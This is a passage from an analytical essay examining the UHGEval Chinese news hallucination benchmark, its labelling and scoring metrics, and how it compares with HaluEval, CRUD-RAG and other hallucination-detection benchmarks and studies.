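All these percentages exclude invalid answers, which were much more common for some models than for others. Baichuan2-53B gave valid answers for only 1,478 items in the sentence test, while other models gave up to 5,130, so 71% of its results are missing. In the keyword test no model exceeded 4,482 items, which suggests that several hundred could not be used in that test. Liang and colleagues don't say why answers were invalid. Some models may have refused to answer, since providers' content filters might block political news, or given replies that the scoring software couldn't read.

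The ranking at the top depends on how missing answers are counted. GPT4-1106 gave 4,752 valid answers in the selective test, of which about 2,868 were correct. If the missing 378 counted as wrong, its accuracy over 5,130 items would be 55.9%, two points behind Xinyu2-70B, which answered all but one. If half of them counted as correct, as expected from random guessing, GPT4-1106 would keep its lead with 59.6%. Neither treatment is obviously right. A newsroom that wants an automatic checker has no use for a refusal, but a researcher studying what models know may reasonably ignore it.

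The problem is worse for Baichuan2-53B. If its filter mostly blocked political stories, its sentence score is based on a different mix of news from the other models' scores, and its rank in that column means little.

### Differences between kinds of news

Liang and colleagues break down the selective results by type of news. The averages here give each of the eleven models equal weight.

| News type | Average of eleven models | GPT4-1106 | Xinyu2-70B | ChatGLM2-6B |
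|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-intensive | 56.5% | 68.73% | 63.13% | 40.94% |
| Document-intensive | 54.4% | 60.19% | 61.47% | 45.56% |
| Number-intensive | 52.1% | 62.04% | 57.07% | 42.63% |
| General | 51.4% | 54.77% | 54.46% | 44.23% |

Nine models did best on knowledge-intensive news, which covers science, technology and healthcare. The researchers suggest that training data contain much general knowledge and many official documents, but little about the small everyday events that fill general news. This fits the closed-book design, in which models rely on what they learned in training. Encyclopaedias and textbooks may repeat a scientific fact many times, whereas a local accident may appear in only one report.

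However, the knowledge-intensive group has only 320 items, so each model's score on it has a standard error of almost three points. If a single model scores two or three points higher on this group than on document-intensive news, that is only weak evidence of a real difference. Agreement among nine models is also weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because they all answered the same 320 items.

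Number-intensive news had the largest share of hallucinated keywords, but models did not easily recognise its fabrications. A model that isn't given the article can judge a match score, for example, only from what it learned in training, while an annotator can check the score against the article.

### GPT-4 as labeller and contestant

The two versions of GPT-4 stand out on this benchmark mostly because of their keyword test results. GPT4-0613 beat the best model outside the GPT-4 family by 16.3 points on keywords and 2.4 on sentences, but scored 2.7 points below Xinyu2-70B in the selective test.

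When Liang and colleagues tested GPT4-0613, they scored it against keyword labels that the model itself had proposed and annotators had checked.

GPT4-0613 had the article while labelling but not while taking the test, so it couldn't simply repeat its earlier answers. This reduces the circularity. But the labels also depend on which words a labeller chooses to mark as wrong, and the model could make similar choices in the test. In the Jiangsu sentence, for example, a person might have marked only "developed", whereas GPT-4 also marked "one of". Another model might recognise that the sentence is dubious and still lose a point for accepting "one of".

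Such habits matter much less in the other two tests, because the label covers the whole continuation and the accurate alternative is a sentence written by a journalist. GPT-4 could still have some advantage, because the dataset contains only fabrications that it found when given the article. That would favour it a little in all three tests, whereas shared labelling habits would favour it mainly in the keyword test, and the scores fit this pattern.

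Liang and colleagues explain the higher keyword scores differently. They think a fluent sentence misleads a model into judging it true, and that judging a single keyword avoids the problem. But the keyword prompt also includes the full continuation, so the model still gets the same fluent sentence. Their explanation should also apply to every model, yet the two versions of GPT-4 scored about 12 points higher on keywords than on sentences, while the other nine models gained an average of 2.4 points and two of those nine scored lower.

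The best evidence against a circular result is that GPT4-1106 scored 69.48% without labelling any of the data. If high scores came only from a model agreeing with its own labels, the labeller should have clearly outscored GPT4-1106, its successor. However, the two are versions of one product and may judge words in much the same way. GPT3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model that extracted the keywords, scored only 53.72%, so coming from the same company as the labeller isn't enough for a high score.

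GPT-4 may also have been better at the task, though not necessarily because it knew more facts. Keywords that repeat the opening, such as "Jiangsu", are usually correct, while new details are usually the invented ones. A capable model could therefore judge keywords by whether they repeat the opening, without knowing anything about the event. Scoring this rule by itself would show how much of the 70% it accounts for, but UHGEval includes no such baseline.

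The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations. Shared labelling habits probably account for some of GPT-4's lead, because the lead is so large in the one test that depends on them. Researchers could test this by having people label a few hundred continuations without seeing GPT-4's verdicts, then scoring all the models again. Until then, the sentence and selective tests are the fairer measure of GPT-4, which in those tests is either only slightly ahead of the best Chinese model or behind it.

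### How other benchmarks obtain their errors

Liang and colleagues justify their dataset mainly by arguing that spontaneous errors differ from induced ones. Their chief example of induced errors, *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), mostly fits that description. It uses 30,000 examples from existing English collections of questions, dialogues and news summaries. For each question, Li, Cheng and colleagues gave ChatGPT the right answer and some background text, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect".

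The prompt also specified the kind of mistake. For questions, the options were contradicting the background text, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, or drawing a conclusion that the text didn't support. In one of the prompt's examples, the question is which highway leads to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, and the answer is changed from "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question, using a different arrangement of the instructions for each, then selected the more plausible one. The wrong answer could be at most about five words longer than the right one, so length was little help in telling them apart.

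HaluEval also has 5,000 spontaneous answers, which Liang and colleagues leave out of their description. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT answer a large set of general user requests three times each and kept the 5,000 requests whose answers differed most. Human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of the responses, or 19.5%. The selection favoured requests likely to produce hallucinations, so this figure, like UHGEval's counts, is not a rate for ordinary use.

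HaluEval therefore contains both induced and spontaneous errors. On the induced sets, ChatGPT recognised hallucinations with an accuracy of 62.59% for questions, 72.40% for dialogues and 58.53% for summaries. Its accuracy on the spontaneous answers was 79.44%, but this does not show that spontaneous errors are easier to recognise, because the sets contain different proportions of errors. In the induced sets each case is equally likely to be right or wrong, while about 80% of the spontaneous answers contain no hallucination. A program that always answered "no hallucination" would score 80.46% on the spontaneous answers, more than any of the eleven models Li and colleagues tested.

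HaDes, an English benchmark from 2022, starts from correct Wikipedia passages. Its builders used software to change some of the words, and annotators then marked which words had become hallucinations. In Wang Dong's report, the software might replace "Lithuania" with "Latvia". This method makes errors easy to locate, but Liang and colleagues object that randomly altered words are distributed differently from those a model gets wrong when it writes freely.

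The UHGEval paper lists two earlier English collections of spontaneous errors. XSum Hallu is its name for the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied. STSN comes from *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2023), in which people labelled freely written text sentence by sentence and concept by concept.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, replace this two-way division with three categories. Natural benchmarks collect errors a model makes while doing its normal task. Semi-natural benchmarks also collect a model's own errors, but arrange or select conditions that make errors more likely, such as withholding the text needed to answer a question. Synthetic benchmarks create the errors directly, and Belikova and Rykov class both HaDes and HaluEval's generated answers as synthetic.

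By these definitions UHGEval is semi-natural. The models were not told to invent anything, but they had to continue a story without its facts, and the ranking rule then selected the candidate that shared the fewest keywords with the article. The word "unconstrained" therefore applies only to how the models wrote the continuations. Belikova and Rykov warn that such datasets overrepresent the kinds of failure their conditions encourage.

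### Whether induced errors can stand in for spontaneous ones

To test their claim, Liang and colleagues propose using a text classifier to sort the hallucinations in several benchmarks by type, then comparing how common each type is. This would show whether the collections differ, but not whether the differences matter for a detector, a program or model that flags hallucinations. A fair test of that would have the same model continue the same news openings both freely and with deliberate errors, have people label both sets, and run the same detectors on each. UHGEval already has half of the material. The studies below each test part of this, but none uses Chinese news.

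*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces the benchmark HALUCHECK, argues that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label, and that they vary between models. When researchers induce errors instead, they know exactly where each one is. They can also produce new test cases at any time, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

*HalluPeer* (2026) shows how rare natural errors can be. Two experts compared 1,161 real reviews of papers submitted to the 2024 NeurIPS conference with the papers themselves, and found hallucinations in only 20 reviews, or 1.7%. They didn't use a detector, so the set isn't limited to errors that software can find.

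Because real errors are so rare, it is hard to test whether detectors trained on synthetic errors can also find real ones. The researchers trained their detectors only on synthetic errors in reviews for another conference, then ran them on the same 1,161 real reviews. False alarms can easily outnumber correct warnings in such a test. A detector that found all 20 real cases but wrongly flagged a tenth of the 1,141 sound reviews would raise about 114 false alarms, and only about 15% of its warnings would be correct. With so few real cases, any measured detection rate is also imprecise. The errors were made by conference reviewers, so the test provides little evidence about errors in text that a model writes freely.

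Detectors that read a model's internal states give Liang and colleagues more support. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a preprint, evaluated 22 detectors on six English datasets. It used AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen accurate one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In four of the datasets, including HaluEval, the prompt supplied both a correct and a hallucinated answer. The preprint says the model wrote its own answers in the other two.

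The DRIFT detector scored 0.96 on HaluEval when the answers were supplied, but 0.62 when the model answered the questions itself. A method that compared only the wording of the supplied answers, without examining the model's internal states, had reached 0.98, so DRIFT's 0.96 may have reflected differences in wording. This matters for the plan to use UHGEval's texts to study models' internal states, because states recorded while a model reads somebody else's error may be a poor guide to what happens when it makes one itself.

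The drop of 0.34 still has two possible causes, because the experiment switched to spontaneous errors and removed the correct answer from the prompt at the same time. On RAGTruth, a collection of freely written answers based on supplied documents, DRIFT scored 0.47. A version trained on RAGTruth did no better, so the failure there wasn't due to training on induced errors.

Some figures in the preprint also conflict. The text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results table lists one at 0.78. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the text-comparison method should score near 0.5 on both datasets of freely written answers, but it scored 0.77 on HaluBench, the one of the two where detectors did well. The fall on HaluEval is large enough to take seriously, but the detailed rankings need checking.

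The proportion of errors in the training data can also affect such comparisons. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) examined detectors trained on RAGTruth and on PsiloQA, a dataset in which 96% of the training examples contain hallucinations. The amount of hallucination the detectors predicted followed the amount in their training data, whatever the test set contained, and the RAGTruth detector consistently predicted too little. A detector trained on induced errors might therefore fail on spontaneous ones only because errors were more common in its training data. Balanced tests such as UHGEval's avoid part of this problem, as do models not specially trained for the task.

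According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English machine translation, Guerreiro and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from a translation system's real hallucinations. Some of the real ones they described oscillate, repeating the same words, and others are partly or wholly detached from the source sentence. Someone who plants errors by changing a name or a date would never produce these. But such failures are easy to spot, whereas a fluent invention like the one about John Cummings looks much more like a planted error.

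### News rewritten to order

The closest recent counterpart to UHGEval's material is a collection of news stories with induced errors, described in *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took articles in English, Russian and Kazakh from Kazakhstani news sites and prompted language models, in the role of a professional news editor, to rewrite them with one of three kinds of error. A fabrication adds plausible details that the article lacks, a contradiction conflicts with the article, and a context inconsistency distorts causes, sequence or emphasis while leaving every number unchanged. Each kind can be mild, moderate or severe. The originals and rewrites total 12,013 texts, which the researchers also turned into speech and back into text to test detectors on transcripts.

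With this method, researchers can ask for equal numbers of mild and severe errors in three languages, whereas Liang and colleagues had to accept whatever errors their models made when writing freely. But the requested errors may be cruder than UHGEval's, which typically involve a couple of keywords in a single sentence. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals, it gave even the mild fabrications and contradictions only about 1.2 to 2.0 out of 5 for credibility and factual accuracy.

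As in UHGEval, the detectors had to judge a text without the original article. Aristombayeva and colleagues tested five small multimodal models on the transcripts without training them for the task. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each of the two classes, then averages the two scores. Only Gemma-3n beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer, scoring 0.58 to 0.63 against about 0.4. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the transcripts contained recognition errors, so the result doesn't apply to the leading systems of 2026. But it shows that small models can still fail at closed-book detection much as UHGEval's models did in 2023.

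Models trained on the rewritten articles did much better, reaching 0.75 to 0.89 on clean text. They also seemed to transfer well. On a mix of 290 truthful articles and 290 false stories debunked by a Kazakhstani fact-checking organisation, the detector ReMBERT scored 0.82 in Russian and 0.88 in Kazakh, slightly higher than on the synthetic test. But people wrote those false stories, so this is evidence about misinformation, not about language models' spontaneous errors.

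Aristombayeva and colleagues then tested whether the detectors were detecting false content or machine-written style. In their synthetic data, a model had written every altered article and a person had written every accurate one, so a detector could succeed on style alone. They had a model rewrite the 290 truthful Russian articles without changing any facts, and counted how often each detector classified a text as hallucinated.

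| Russian text | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people, truthful | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| Written by people, false | 100% | 96.2% |
| Rewritten by a model, truthful | 100% | 58.6% |
| Rewritten by a model, false | 98.6% | 89.3% |

ReMBERT flagged every faithful rewrite as false, so it couldn't tell true from false at all in machine-written text. The second detector, mDeBERTa, could do so to some extent but still wrongly flagged more than half of the faithful rewrites. Both could tell true from false in human-written text, though the researchers acknowledge that the debunked stories also differ from the truthful articles in source and style.

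UHGEval's spontaneous errors don't remove this problem. In its sentence and selective tests, a journalist wrote every accurate continuation and a model wrote every hallucinated one. A model that could recognise machine writing might score well without checking any facts, and one that rated machine writing as more natural would score below 50%, as ChatGLM2-6B did. The models in UHGEval had only three worked examples to learn from, so they were less likely to pick up the difference than a detector trained on thousands of labelled articles. The keyword test largely avoids the problem if its accurate and hallucinated words come from the same machine-written sentence, as they appear to, but it is also the test most exposed to any biases in GPT-4's labelling. Using faithful machine-written continuations, checked by people, as the accurate examples would make the other two tests fairer.

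## Scoring the continuations that models write themselves

In UHGEval's generative test, a model writes its own continuation, so the result doesn't depend on how well it recognises errors in other texts. But the test is hard to score because the continuations are new and have no labels, whereas annotators labelled the texts for the other two tests in advance. Liang and colleagues ruled out human judges because checking thousands of continuations would amount to annotating a new dataset. They also doubted that software could reliably detect hallucinations in new text, since if it could, annotated datasets would be unnecessary. Instead, they used four metrics to measure how similar each continuation was to the reference text.

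### What the metrics compare

The prompt again tells the model that it is a Xinhua news worker, but this time asks it to help complete an article. It gives the headline, date and opening, and one worked example, in which the Xinhua reporter Gui Juan wrote on 27 October 2016 that the tomb inscriptions of two Tang dynasty court musicians had turned up at a university in Luoyang. The sample continuation says where in the city the stones came from and that one of them is 47 centimetres long and wide. Nobody could infer these details from the opening, so the example shows the model that a good continuation contains new and exact facts.

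BLEU-4, a metric from machine translation, looks for runs of one to four consecutive tokens that the continuation shares with the reference text. If pₙ is the share of the continuation's runs of length n that also appear in the reference text, the core of the score is

BLEU-4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. Keyword precision (kwPrec) checks only whether each keyword appears word for word in the reference text. BERTScore uses a language model to represent the meaning of each token in context, matches each token with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. It can therefore credit a synonym, which the other metrics can't.

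A sentence from Li Xiang's report on green food in Jiangsu shows how these measures relate to truth. Slightly shortened, it reads "61 award-winning producers signed an integrity pact". The table compares it with two invented continuations, treating "award-winning" as one word.

| Invented continuation | Agrees with Li? | BLEU-4 | Words in common, in order | kwPrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 award-winning producers signed an integrity pact | No | 81% | 6 of 7 | 75% |
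| Sixty-one winning firms put their names to a pledge of honesty | Yes | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The kwPrec of 75% assumes that GPT-3.5-Turbo, which extracts the keywords, would return "60", "award-winning producers", "signed" and "integrity pact". BERTScore would score the second sentence much more fairly, but it would also give the first a very high score because only one number differs. It largely handles different wording but not small factual errors, which are mostly what UHGEval's annotators found.

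The length of the reference text creates another difficulty. Liang and colleagues compare each continuation with the whole remainder of the article, which averages about 630 characters, while a typical continuation has about 46. Standard BLEU multiplies the score by a penalty when the text is shorter than its reference. Here the penalty would be

e^(1 − 630/46) ≈ 0.000003,

which would reduce every score to almost nothing. The published BLEU-4 scores are around 10%, so the researchers presumably left the penalty out.

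The maximum ROUGE-L score is low for the same reason. A 46-character continuation copied exactly from the article would cover only about 7% of the reference text. Under the common version of ROUGE-L, which weights coverage of both texts equally, it would score 2 × 46 ÷ (46 + 630), or 13.6%. The paper doesn't specify which version it uses, but a ROUGE-L score of 7% doesn't mean that 93% of a continuation is wrong.

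### The 2023 scores

The table lists the eleven models in the order of their selective accuracy, so that the two kinds of result are easy to compare.

| Model | Selective rank | kwPrec | BERTScore | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4-1106 | 1 | 30.94% | 67.38% | 8.62% | 6.86% | 44.83 |
| Xinyu2-70B | 2 | 33.93% | 68.97% | 13.41% | 7.05% | 51.10 |
| GPT4-0613 | 3 | 28.47% | 67.36% | 10.74% | 7.19% | 44.41 |
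| Qwen-14B | 4 | 32.95% | 66.96% | 12.72% | 6.54% | 45.85 |
| Baichuan2-53B | 5 | 26.45% | 67.65% | 10.06% | 7.55% | 49.40 |
| Aquila-34B | 6 | 34.36% | 67.51% | 11.80% | 6.04% | 43.76 |
| Xinyu-7B | 7 | 28.64% | 67.32% | 10.30% | 6.52% | 49.84 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 8 | 25.51% | 65.69% | 8.84% | 6.96% | 46.04 |
| InternLM-20B | 9 | 31.10% | 67.92% | 14.89% | 7.96% | 51.55 |
| GPT3.5-Turbo | 10 | 27.74% | 66.39% | 9.02% | 6.30% | 39.04 |
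| ChatGLM2-6B | 11 | 24.53% | 64.89% | 9.17% | 7.17% | 46.27 |

On average, between 24.53% and 34.36% of a model's keywords appeared in the real article. That range is too wide to be chance. A score between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50, so with about 5,000 continuations the standard error of a model's average is at most 0.7 points. But the top two models, Aquila-34B and Xinyu2-70B, are only 0.43 points apart, which is too close to tell which is better. BERTScore varies less, from about 65% to 69%. Two unrelated sentences in the same language usually score well above zero on it, so 65% indicates less similarity than it seems to.

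A model with a kwPrec of 30% may not have invented the other 70% of its keywords. A continuation with a higher kwPrec can also still contain a hallucination. The Jiangsu sentence that InternLM-20B wrote has a kwPrec of 50%, higher than any model's average in this test, and it is in the dataset because annotators confirmed that it contained a hallucination.

The annotators' labels also suggest that many of the unmatched keywords are harmless. Every continuation in the dataset contains a hallucination, and the ranking rule favoured candidates with low kwPrec, yet annotators rejected only 25% to 31% of the keywords, depending on the type of news. In the generative test, 66% to 75% of keywords did not match the article. If the new continuations were no worse than those in the dataset, annotators would have accepted more than half of the unmatched keywords.

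Liang and colleagues praise the results of InternLM-20B, Xinyu2-70B and Aquila-34B, but warn that Aquila may owe its scores to its comparatively short continuations. The concern is reasonable, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to go wrong, and neither kwPrec nor BLEU without its brevity penalty lowers the score of a short continuation. But the figures give it little support, since length and kwPrec are almost unrelated across the eleven models. GPT3.5-Turbo wrote the shortest continuations, at 39 characters, and came eighth on kwPrec. Aquila's were only about one character shorter than those of the two GPT-4 versions, while Xinyu2-70B, close behind Aquila on kwPrec, wrote some of the longest.

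Length seems to matter more for ROUGE-L, with short texts scoring lower. InternLM wrote the longest continuations and ranked first. Aquila and GPT3.5-Turbo wrote the two shortest, and Aquila ranked last, just below GPT3.5-Turbo. Aquila's continuations therefore have both the best kwPrec and the worst ROUGE-L of all eleven models.

### Good judges and good writers

GPT4-1106 was the best model at recognising the real continuation but came last on BLEU-4. InternLM-20B came first on BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, although its selective accuracy was no better than guessing.

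Spearman's rank correlation shows how far two rankings agree overall. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then for eleven models

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (11 × 120).

For selective accuracy and kwPrec, the squared differences add up to 108, so ρ is 0.51. For BLEU-4 they add up to 192, of which GPT4-1106 contributes 100, so ρ is 0.13. For BERTScore ρ is 0.53, and for ROUGE-L it is 0.02.

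With only eleven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.62 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. The figures are compatible with a moderate link between recognising hallucinations and writing reliably, or with no link. Several models also scored so close to 50% in the selective test that their order there is partly random, which would lower the measured correlation even if the link were real. Recognition tests are evidence of reliable writing only if models that recognise hallucinations better also write more reliably. Liang and colleagues describe this assumption as a weakness of such tests and a reason for adding the generative one, but their results neither firmly support nor refute it.

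The metrics don't agree with one another any better. The rank correlation between kwPrec and ROUGE-L is about −0.3, even though both are supposed to measure overlap with the same article. When one of these metrics disagrees with selective accuracy, the cause may be a flaw in the metric.

GPT4-1106's low BLEU-4 score is probably an example of this. GPT4-1106 and InternLM used the article's keywords about equally often (kwPrec of 30.94% and 31.10%), but InternLM used more of the article's exact phrases (BLEU-4 of 14.89%, against 8.62% for GPT4-1106). Chinese news is full of fixed expressions, and a model trained on more of it is likely to reproduce them. GPT4-1106's lower score would then reflect a style less like a Xinhua reporter's rather than lower accuracy.

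Liang and colleagues suggest that the GPT models did poorly because Chinese made up less than 5% of the Common Crawl web text in their training data. That could explain a difference in phrasing, but it is harder to reconcile with GPT-4's lead on the recognition tests, which used the same Chinese stories.

### What a low score can mean

A continuation can score low because the model made something up, because it includes a true fact that the reporter left out, such as the name of Alba Berlin's real coach, or because it reports the right facts in other words. BERTScore reduces the effect of wording, but none of the four metrics distinguishes an invented name from a correct one that the article doesn't mention. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that freely written text brings in many people and facts absent from the reference text, which makes it hard to verify. They recommend using metrics of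 wording and meaning together, which is sensible but still wouldn't show whether a name missing from the article is correct.

Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, found a wider gap between wording and meaning. They used GPT-3.5 to translate two collections of English conversations into Mandarin, Hindi and Farsi, checked the translations by hand, and had six models reply. They scored the replies with ROUGE-L and with an entailment test, which estimates whether one text follows from another.

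In Mandarin, every model's ROUGE-L score was below 1.5% on both BlendedSkillTalk and DailyDialog. On BlendedSkillTalk, all six models scored above 80% for entailment. On DailyDialog, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.02% for ROUGE-L and 93.56% for entailment. Das and colleagues conclude that the models used different words from the reference replies but stayed factually consistent.

The ROUGE-L scores are so low that the software may be partly responsible. A program that treats each unspaced Chinese sentence as a single word will find a match only when two sentences are identical. Das and colleagues don't describe in the study's main text how they split the Mandarin replies into words.

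The entailment scores are not dependable either. In Mandarin, they ranged from 26.83% to 96.46% on DailyDialog, and GPT-3.5 scored lowest there despite scoring 80.53% on BlendedSkillTalk. In Farsi, GPT-4o scored 5.51% for entailment but 99.90% on FactCC, another automatic measure of consistency, and the two scores can't both be right about the same replies. The study is good evidence that automatic metrics can disagree completely, but weak evidence that Mandarin replies contain few hallucinations. Human labels for a sample of replies would show which metric to trust, and Das and colleagues say future work could add detailed human evaluation.

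### Whether the task is fair

The task would have a problem even with a perfect metric, because a model that never saw a report of the Alba Berlin match has no basis for stating that the league had moved the game forward by a day. With minor stories like this one, the model must often guess or avoid specifics.

The second strategy scores higher. Suppose a model had continued the Jiangsu report with "Jiangsu will continue to promote green food production". Li's article contains the phrases "Jiangsu" and "promote green food production", so kwPrec could reach 100% for a sentence with no news in it. A model that tried to name the next step in the campaign would risk a much lower score if Li hadn't mentioned that step, even if it was correct.

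A model can also score well from memory, if it saw an article often enough in training to reproduce part of it. It then gets credit for the article's exact wording as well as its facts, an advantage it loses when asked to continue a new story. Some would call the score legitimate anyway, because the test is meant to draw on what models have learned.

Xinyu2-70B was specially trained on news, so it is the obvious model to suspect of having memorized the articles. It came first on BERTScore and second on kwPrec and BLEU-4. These results don't prove memorization, because it could have scored as well by only learning to write like Xinhua, and the smaller Xinyu-7B, which had similar training, came sixth on kwPrec and BLEU-4. Testing each model on articles published after its training would help to separate memory from style.

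The prompt also gives the model no way to decline. The model has to act as a Xinhua journalist and, after seeing a continuation full of exact details, write another. A careful assistant might reply that it needs the reporter's notes, or leave a gap for the coach's name. That reply would share few keywords with the article and would probably score below the sentence about John Cummings, which mentions Alba Berlin. The scoring therefore favours guessing, a fault that Kalai and colleagues find in most tests.

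Ten of the eleven models produced between 4,978 and 5,130 valid continuations, while Baichuan2-53B produced only 3,837. As in the other tests, the paper doesn't explain why its other continuations were invalid, so the counts don't show how often models tried to decline.

Liang and colleagues defend the generative test as the closest of the three to real use. They are right that people use language models mainly to write, and that the other two tests measure writing only indirectly. For news, though, the test resembles real use only in what the model produces, since the prompt includes no reporter's notes to work from.

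### Continuing a story with sources at hand

*CRUD-RAG* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later Chinese benchmark that shares several researchers with UHGEval, gives models some of that missing material. It tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. One of its tasks is news continuation, with 10,728 items.

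They gathered about 300,000 articles that Chinese news sites had published after July 2023, choosing recent news so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They used the first half of each test article as the opening and the second half as the reference text. They then searched Baidu for each sentence of the second half and added related reports to the database, leaving out the test articles and anything too similar to them. The database therefore holds most of the facts needed to reconstruct the real ending. This gives the model more help than a journalist with a new story would have, though its position resembles that of a journalist following up a story that others have covered.

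Lyu and colleagues adapted a question-based metric into RAGQuestEval because they thought BLEU and ROUGE depended too much on overall phrasing. Software writes questions about the people, things and other key details in the reference text, then tries to answer them from the model's continuation. Recall is the share of questions the continuation answers at all. Precision is the average similarity between those answers and the correct ones, measured by the words they share. If a continuation answers two of three questions, one perfectly and one with a similarity of 0.5, recall is 2/3 and precision is 0.75.

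The formula printed in the paper divides the precision total by the number of questions, including unanswered ones. With that formula, precision could never exceed recall, but it does in many of the published scores, so the researchers evidently used the version described here.

One test article begins with a government notice that mobile apps must register with the authorities. In the real second half, the ministry allows a ten-month transition period. If a model writes "six months", the question about the period's length gets a wrong answer and precision falls. If the model doesn't mention the period, only recall falls. Together, the two scores separate errors from omissions, which kwPrec can't do.

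However, the questions come only from the reference text, so the metric doesn't check what a model adds. If a model invented a ministry spokesman and a quotation, no question would cover them, and the score would fall only if the invention confused the answers to other questions. kwPrec, by contrast, penalizes every unmatched addition, even a true one. Ignoring additions is the more serious fault in a measure of hallucination, because invented additions make up much of what UHGEval's annotators found.

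To save money, Lyu and colleagues ran the experiments on a fifth of the dataset. All the models in the table were given retrieved passages to work from.

| Model | Question precision | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.89% | 18.85% | 84.45% | 4.48% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 30.34% | 19.47% | 84.91% | 5.58% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 28.62% | 14.21% | 71.75% | 3.97% |
| Qwen-7B | 28.06% | 15.31% | 77.94% | 7.10% |
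| Qwen-14B | 27.89% | 18.48% | 82.97% | 5.70% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 26.96% | 17.78% | 83.99% | 3.66% |
| Qwen2-7B | 26.90% | 16.76% | 83.82% | 2.94% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 20.68% | 13.35% | 68.51% | 2.06% |

These scores aren't comparable with UHGEval's, because the continuations are much longer (160 to 370 characters for the models from 2023) and the reference text is different. The two versions of GPT-4 have the highest scores on every measure except BLEU, where Qwen-7B, which wrote the shortest continuations of the 2023 models, comes first. An inability to write Chinese news therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-4's weak results in UHGEval. When the prompt included relevant passages, GPT-4 used them at least as well as the Chinese models did.

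The scores are still low in absolute terms. GPT-3.5's continuations answered only 24.68% of the questions, and those answers had a precision of 26.96%. When GPT-3.5 summarised news events, it reached a recall of 46.18% and a precision of 68.06%. The gap is understandable because a summary has to cover a stated event, whereas a continuation can go in many directions and only the one the reporter took earns credit on the questions.

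Longer passages helped more than most other changes to the system. When Lyu and colleagues replaced sixteen passages of 64 tokens with two of 512, keeping the total amount of text the same, GPT-3.5's precision rose from 26.09% to 30.91% and its recall from 23.39% to 28.27%. The gain in precision was at least as large as the gain from switching to GPT-4. The researchers think long passages preserve the structure of an article, which helps a model continue one. Changing the search method or the model that encodes the passages moved precision by less than two points.

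The experiments don't show how much retrieval adds, because every run used at least two retrieved passages and none tested the models on the story openings alone. Going from two passages to ten raised precision by only about two points. The researchers also didn't measure whether the search found the right passages for this task, because they considered relevance too vague for an open-ended continuation. A detail scored as wrong could therefore mean that the search failed, that the model didn't use the retrieved passages, or that it wrote something true about a different subject.

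The newest models in these results, GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B, came out in May and June 2024. GPT-4o scored about the same as the GPT-4 version from a year earlier, which Lyu and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark was still challenging. It could equally mean that the metric leaves little room for improvement, since even a flawless continuation would score poorly if it took the story in another direction. Models from 2025 and 2026 may write far more accurate continuations, but neither these scores nor UHGEval's can show whether they do.

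Lyu and colleagues also turned 5,130 of UHGEval's hallucinated continuations into a correction task. They had GPT-4 rewrite each one using the annotators' labels, and put the real news into the database so that a model could find the correct facts. In one example, the faulty sentence says China and Saudi Arabia have had diplomatic relations for 25 years, and the matching news passage says 26. Their paper wrongly describes UHGEval as a benchmark that instructs models to produce hallucinations.

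GPT-3.5 reached a precision of 65.07% and a recall of 80.85% on the correction task, far above its scores for continuation. The comparison overstates its skill at correction, because most of each faulty sentence was already correct, and a system that returned the sentence unchanged would also answer many of the questions. Still, correction scores are easier to interpret because correction, unlike continuation, has a definite right answer.

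### Using a model as the judge

Another way to score a continuation is to have a strong language model judge it. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, did this on a large scale at Meta to train models on English text. They split web documents into an opening and the next 128 tokens, had a small model (1.4 billion parameters) generate up to sixteen continuations of each opening, and rewarded those the judge preferred. In the main experiments on factual accuracy and quality, the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

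For factual accuracy, the judge sees the opening, the human author's continuation and the model's continuation. The prompt tells it to treat the human text as the main reference but to use its general knowledge as well. It then chooses one of three labels, which determine the reward:

| Label | What it covers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | Consistent with the human text and known facts | 1 |
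| Possible hallucination | Uncertain or invented material that is not clearly false | 0.5 |
| Definite hallucination | Clear errors, impossible claims or contradictions | 0 |

This deals with several faults of the overlap metrics, because the judge can recognise a paraphrase and accept a true statement that the human author left out. If a continuation of the Alba Berlin story named Saša Obradović, a judge with knowledge of the club's history should choose the first label. A judge without information about him might choose "possible" for both Obradović and John Cummings. The method therefore depends on the judge's knowledge of the subject, which is likely to be poor for minor local news.

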